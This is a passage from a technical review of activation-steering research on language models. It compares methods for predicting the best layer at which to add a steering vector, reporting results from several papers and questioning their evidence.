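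In other kinds of steering, too, vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared manual steering vectors with vectors predicted by a neural network. The two kinds imitated authors' styles about equally well, although they were almost perpendicular to each other at every layer tested. In the experiments on hints in multiple-choice questions, Nguyen and colleagues compared a vector from layer 3 of Gemma 3 12B with three vectors for the same hint made with other question sets. Those three had similarities of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, but the layer 3 vector pointed in a different direction. This is unsurprising, because difference-of-means directions also drift with depth. The layer 3 vector still worked on questions from one of the other sets.

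Sinii and colleagues moved all-layer mathematics vectors from one model to another in the same family, keeping each vector at its original layer. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the chat version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 74%. However, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly reduced the accuracy of the 7B chat model, from 35.8% to 34.8%. Still, a direction that is useful at one layer often seems to remain useful there after fine-tuning, even though a different direction is useful a few layers later.

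These results may not apply to concepts such as refusal or happiness. The layer-by-layer study covers only mathematics, in two models. A model can improve at mathematics in many ways, such as starting its answer well or not stopping too soon, but there may be fewer ways to make it refuse a request. Cai and colleagues tested five models and added science, coding and instruction following, but a program can check the answers to these tasks too.

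Training can also produce a vector that raises the score by using directions the model doesn't normally use. Cai and colleagues ranked directions by how much the model's activations vary along them. The top tenth accounted for only 1–2% of their trained vectors' squared length, compared with 10% for a random vector. The trained vectors therefore mostly push the stream in directions where it normally varies little, so a difference-of-means vector for a concept might behave quite differently across the same layers.

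## Predicting good injection layers without steering

A full layer sweep takes many steered runs, and training a separate vector for every layer takes more. Several methods avoid both by computing a score for each layer from the model's unsteered activations and steering at the layer with the highest score. Each score implies a hypothesis about why injection windows exist, so how well it predicts good layers is evidence for or against that hypothesis.

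The simplest hypothesis is that steering works where the model represents the concept most clearly. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) trained a probe at every layer, ranked the layers by the probes' accuracy and steered at the top few. But earlier comparisons of reading and steering showed that a probe can succeed at layers where steering fails, so later methods use more specific criteria.

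### Concepts the output can already read

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, by Jayadev Billa, replaces the trained probe with the logit lens. It uses prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and computes at each layer l

A(l) = share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer l ranks the right answer first

Billa calls this score, together with two supporting measures, the Linear Accessibility Profile. The idea is that steering works once the steering vector lines up with the unembedding, because the vector itself then raises the score of the right token, and this direct part accounts for most of the effect.

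Billa tested whether A predicts which concepts can be steered at all, using 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each pair's highest A at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of a difference-of-means vector. In Gemma 2 2B, Europe and Asia had a peak A of 0.41, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.198. For ancient and modern, both numbers were zero. Values of A from Qwen2.5 1.5B also predicted the effects in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

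Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score zero on both measures. Among pairs with a peak A above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in the Qwen and Llama models, but only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B (12 pairs) and Pythia 2.8B (9 pairs). Differences in steering strength may also have contributed to the correlation, because the experiment added the raw vectors. The paper lists vector lengths for ten concepts in Gemma. The two concepts that hardly steered had vectors of length 2 and 14, while the other eight had lengths from 38 to 149.

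Billa also steered Gemma 2 2B at every layer on five kinds of factual prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. For all five, A was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, near the end of this 26-block model. The effect of steering followed the same pattern. At layer 13, steering changed the probability of the target answer by at most 0.006. A vector from London to Paris had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it led the model to continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

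The table shows how much steering raised the probability of the target answer at the layer that each rule selects.

| Prompts | Best possible layer | Highest A | Always second-to-last | Most accurate probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
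| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The layer with the highest A was the best one or almost as good in every case. But always steering at the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, did nearly as well. The rule for A also excludes the last layer. Otherwise it would select the last layer for geography, even though steering there has almost no effect. The results for word changes and analogies are uncertain because their vectors came from only four and three prompts with the target answer, respectively. Probe accuracy was a poor guide because the probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

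A and the steering effect both rise towards the end of the model, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Across the 130 combinations of layer and prompt type, their rank correlation was 0.777. After Billa controlled for layer number, a correlation of 0.507 remained, though for geography alone it was 0.372 and not statistically significant. This control removes only a straight-line trend, but both quantities stay near zero for most of the model and then jump, so any score that jumps in the last quarter would probably still correlate somewhat with the steering effect. A stricter test would compare how well the A for geography and the A for arithmetic predict the good layers for geography.

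A more basic problem is that every target is a single token. A measures whether the unembedding can read that token, and the test measures whether steering promotes it. This favours vectors that act directly on the output, like the last-layer mathematics vectors that mostly supplied an opening word. The late window may therefore apply only to promoting a known word, not to using a concept in general. Billa agrees that longer answers still need testing.

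Results with the tuned lens, a trained correction to the logit lens, fit this explanation. The tuned lens makes answers readable two to five layers earlier than the plain logit lens, but it selected worse layers for four of the five prompt types. Steering at those layers had between −2% and 88% of the best possible effect. If readability in general were what mattered, the tuned lens should have selected better layers.

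The model seems to have some of the factual information at layers where steering fails. Billa trained a small network to adjust the activations before the unembedding, and it reached 91% accuracy on sequences by layer 5. The paper states that such networks exceed 70% at layer 15 for all five prompt types, but in its results, accuracy on word changes and analogies does not exceed 65% at any layer.

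Another measurement counts against the idea, from *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, that steering benefits from how much later layers can still change. Billa added tiny random vectors at each layer and recorded how strongly the final token scores responded. Steering towards facts worked worst where this response was strongest, with rank correlations of −0.73 to −0.99 across layers. Depth could explain these correlations too, because the steering effect rises steeply near the last layer.

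### Agreement between examples

A single vector can stand for a concept only if the examples roughly agree on its direction. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used this idea to choose layers for 20 behaviours, such as hedging, humour and constantly mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. They combined five pairs of opposite instructions with 100 questions, which gave them 500 activation differences per layer. If d_i is the difference for example i at the last token of the prompt, their score is

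alignment(l) = average of cos(d_i(l), d_j(l)) over all pairs of examples i and j

The whole procedure is called GRACE. The steering vector itself comes from different activations, averaged over the model's responses, because this made steering work better.

They then treated steering as a search for the best combination of layer and strength. A language model rated the steered answers for the behaviour and for coherence, each from 0 to 100, and the value of a setting was

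U(l, α) = (behaviour score + coherence score) / 2

An optimiser tried 50 settings, using earlier results to choose each new one. With all layers available, it took 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of the best U it eventually found. When Robertson and colleagues limited it to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, it took 8.2. The average reduction was 39.8%, and the best result was about as good as with all layers available.

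Searching fewer layers should save trials however one selects them, so this result doesn't show that alignment is needed. Fifteen layers from the middle of the model would be a good comparison, and the best settings suggest they would do well. In Gemma 3 27B, 16 of the 20 behaviours did best between layers 28 and 34, or 45% to 55% of the way through. In Llama 3.3 70B, 19 did best between layers 24 and 45 (30% to 56%). In Gemma 2 2B, 14 did best at layers 14 to 17 (54% to 65%).

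However, the restricted search did noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, by up to 10.8 points. In Gemma 2 2B, four behaviours did best at layers 24 or 25, including talk of the Golden Gate Bridge. Alignment for the bridge was highest at early layers, so the restricted search missed the late ones and reached a U of only 46 to 48, compared with 53 to 59 for the full search. In most of the eight failures, agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement during the response followed different patterns across layers. Adding the 15 layers with the highest agreement during the response reduced the failures to four.

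Steering toward a professional tone worked best at layer 2 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 in Llama and layer 49 in Gemma 3 27B, with a U of about 93 in each model. These models probably write professionally without steering, so almost any layer would score well, and we can learn little from which one scored best.

Plotting U against layer and strength gives a landscape, and its shape also depends on the behaviour. Some behaviours have a broad summit, where many neighbouring settings work. Others have a narrow peak, where a small change in layer or strength spoils the result. To explain the difference, Robertson and colleagues define

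granularity = agreement between examples with the same question / agreement between all examples

Granularity is high when different instructions give a similar direction for one question but the direction changes from question to question. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction within a layer. Behaviours with higher granularity took more trials (correlation 0.44) and had a lower best U (−0.46). These correlations are moderate, but a plausible explanation is that the average vector is a poor compromise between questions. A behaviour may therefore have a narrow window even if the model represents it at many layers.

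### Separability, agreement and spread

Choosing several layers at once makes a sweep much more expensive, since a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, addressed this by scoring each layer separately:

S(l) = D(l) + C(l)

D is the separability of the two classes of example, those with the behaviour and those without it:

D = B / (B + W)

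Here B is the variation between the two class averages along the steering vector, and W is the variation within the classes. C is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each example's difference. A layer scores well if the classes are far apart and the examples' differences point in similar directions.

Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, report that separability alone reliably identifies the best steering layer. Their measure, d′, is usually defined in the same way as Henry's separation score. With that definition and two classes of equal size,

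D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so d′ and D rank layers in the same order.

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) gives higher scores to layers where the examples' differences are more spread out. It rescales the activations so that every coordinate has the same overall spread, then treats each example's difference as a point. The score is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of straight lines that connects all the points.

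They prove that this score and separability can rank layers in opposite orders. Keep the class averages fixed, and multiply every example's deviation from its class average by σ. Then

tree length = σ × (tree length at σ = 1)

D = B / (B + σ²W)

A larger σ lengthens the tree and lowers D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average difference has length 1, and that each example's difference also has a random part of length σ, spread evenly over 100 dimensions. The scores are then roughly:

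| Score | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separability D | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agreement with the steering vector, C | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Alignment between examples, as in GRACE | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Typical distance between two differences | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| The same distance after scaling all differences to length 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

D, C and alignment all favour the layer with less variation, whereas TopoSteer favours the layer with more because it adds up distances between differences. The proof shows that the methods can disagree, but it doesn't show which is right or explain why a layer with more scattered examples should be better for steering.

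Tuc Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six yes/no datasets about personality and beliefs. With steering at one layer, the average probability of the matching answer was, in per cent:

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Separability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
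| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

In the two largest Qwen models, choosing a layer at random worked about as well as any method, because steering hardly changed the answers at any layer. We can't use these models to judge which hypothesis is better. Choosing by separability alone did worse than choosing at random in three of the five models, which is hard to reconcile with the results for d′.

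The paper's summary of its results is also too favourable to the main method. It reports that, over sets of one, two and three layers, TopoSteer has 10 wins, one tie and four losses against LayerNavigator. Those results are for the directions-only variant, which scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree. The main version has seven wins, one tie and seven losses.

The variant's largest gains all come from Qwen2.5 3B. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, and the matching answer had an average probability of 51.6%. The variant selected layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and the probability was 84.9%. This is surprising because late vectors usually do badly in two-choice tests. Answer bias may explain the result. A model that answers "No" too often would score about 50% on a balanced test, so a late vector that favours "Yes" could correct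 more answers than it makes wrong. Separate results for questions where the matching answer is "Yes" and where it is "No" would show whether this happened.

### Class averages on opposite sides of zero

The rule in *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) uses one direction for the whole model. Dang and Ngo compute a difference of means at every layer and keep the one with the highest average cosine similarity to all the others. Call this direction u. They steer at every layer where

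(μ₊ · u) × (μ₋ · u) < 0

μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for examples with and without the behaviour. The condition means the two averages lie on opposite sides of zero along u. For refusal in Qwen2.5 7B, both averages were close to zero in the early layers, moved to opposite sides in the middle layers, and came closer together again near the end.

This rule depends on where zero is. Class averages of 3 and −1 pass, while averages of 7 and 3 fail, although both pairs are 4 apart. There is no obvious reason for this to matter when adding a vector, since the addition shifts both classes equally. The rule makes more sense for Dang and Ngo's method, which rotates the activations around zero within a plane.

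Dang and Ngo tested their method on refusal in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. Gemma 2 2B solved 69% of a set of school mathematics problems under steering and 70% without it. With an earlier rotation method, it solved only 8%. But the new method changes both the choice of layers and the rotation formula, which now preserves the length of the activation. Dang and Ngo report that undoing either change made the results much worse. However, steering at fewer layers also means less steering in total, so a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a better test of the rule itself.

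### A different layer for every prompt

The layer that works best on average for a behaviour may work poorly for many individual prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this on 13 of the multiple-choice datasets from the reliability study by Tan and colleagues, with the same two models. For each prompt, they found the layer where steering changed the answer most in the intended direction. This layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B. Using each prompt's own best layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

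Some gain of this kind is guaranteed, because the best of 32 layers can't be worse than a fixed one. Predicting the best layer in advance is harder. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from an embedding of the prompt, a vector that summarises its meaning. On new prompts, the predicted layers raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama, roughly a third of the possible gain, and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen, roughly a seventh. The method also helped when they compared the probabilities of whole responses. In Llama, steering towards safer responses had an average effect of −0.05 at the fixed layer and 0.86 at the predicted ones.

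Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, suggest that in yes/no tests such a network largely learns from the prompt which answer to push for. They studied the same six traits as TopoSteer in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, and trained a network to rank the layers for each prompt. On prompts where the model initially gave the matching answer a probability below 99%, steering at the three top-ranked layers raised that answer's probability by an average of 26.3 percentage points in Llama and 13.8 in Aya, compared with 22.6 and 13.4 for the best fixed set of three layers.

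They then tried a simpler method, which used one fixed set of layers for prompts whose matching answer is "Yes" and another for "No", with a classifier trained to predict which applied. The ranking network beat this method in only 4 of 12 comparisons in Llama and none of 12 in Aya. A fixed set of layers can favour one answer over the other, so choosing layers for a prompt is partly a way of choosing an answer. The same could be true of the multiple-choice results in *Where to Steer*, given the answer-letter bias that Tan and colleagues found.

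Nelwan and Wicaksono argue that the prompts also contain finer information about layers. In all twelve settings they tested, a prompt's own best three layers worked better than the best three for another prompt with the same answer. But no other set can beat a prompt's own best set, so this result was nearly certain in advance. The size of the difference would be better evidence.

Their exhaustive search, which tried all 4,960 sets of three layers for every prompt, is more useful for understanding the window. The three layers with the largest individual effects came within about 2.6 points of the best set on average, and pairs of layers hardly reinforced each other. The effective layers formed a band in the middle, where the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. A similarity of 0.65 is an angle of about 49 degrees, which is too wide to fit the paper's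 description of these vectors as nearly collinear. Layers in this band can apparently replace one another even though their vectors differ considerably.

These experiments also tested LayerNavigator independently. Steering at its sets of three layers raised the probability of the matching answer by 16 to 25 points for all six traits in Llama, but lowered it by 6 to 9 points for three of the six in Aya. Its score therefore doesn't reliably identify useful layers across models.

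Steering at more layers can also do more harm, partly because it adds more in total. With one layer, the set chosen by average individual effect turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones over 2,400 tests. With five layers at full or reduced strength, it turned 249 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 228 wrong ones.

### Where the hypotheses conflict

The clearest conflict is between facts and behaviours in Gemma 2 2B. In the GRACE experiments, 14 of the 20 behaviours did best at layers 14 to 17, where the logit lens could read few or none of the right factual answers. If steering required readable answers, these layers should have worked poorly. The two studies used different versions of the model, one with chat training and one without, but the difference between the tests probably matters more. Steering towards "Paris" can rely on the direct part of the effect, while steering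 towards a humorous answer, like the function-vector tasks, depends on later blocks to produce the right words.

If this is right, behaviours that consist of repeating particular words should have later windows. The evidence in Gemma 2 2B is mixed. Steering worked best at layer 25 for talk of Google and layer 24 for the Golden Gate Bridge, but at layer 17 for cooking and layer 19 for the sea, which also call for a special vocabulary.

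GRACE and the directions-only version of TopoSteer conflict almost completely, since one favors agreement between examples on a direction and the other favors disagreement. The way the researchers built their examples may explain part of this conflict. In GRACE, the two prompts in a pair contain the same question under opposite instructions. In the yes/no datasets, the two prompts end in different answers, so the difference between them includes "Yes" minus "No" for half of the examples and the reverse for the other half. These parts cancel in the steering vector but make the examples look scattered.

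Tuc Nguyen and colleagues found that this divided the 700 examples into two equal groups at all 32 layers of the model they examined. A high spread may therefore partly reflect how strongly a layer represents the answer word, and GRACE's examples contain no such division. The answer word can't be the whole explanation, because removing the yes/no direction left TopoSteer's five highest-scoring layers unchanged in the task the paper shows in detail.

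The disagreement over separability is harder to explain, because d′ and D measure nearly the same thing. It could come from differences in task or steering strength. The TopoSteer comparison added each layer's raw vector at α = 1, which could have been an unsuitable strength even for a layer with good separability.

Deciding between these hypotheses would require computing all the scores for the same concepts, with both kinds of example pair, and testing several steering strengths at every layer. The comparison should include a random layer, the middle layer and the second-to-last layer. The middle and second-to-last layers already do well in many of these experiments, so a score is useful only if it picks layers that do better.
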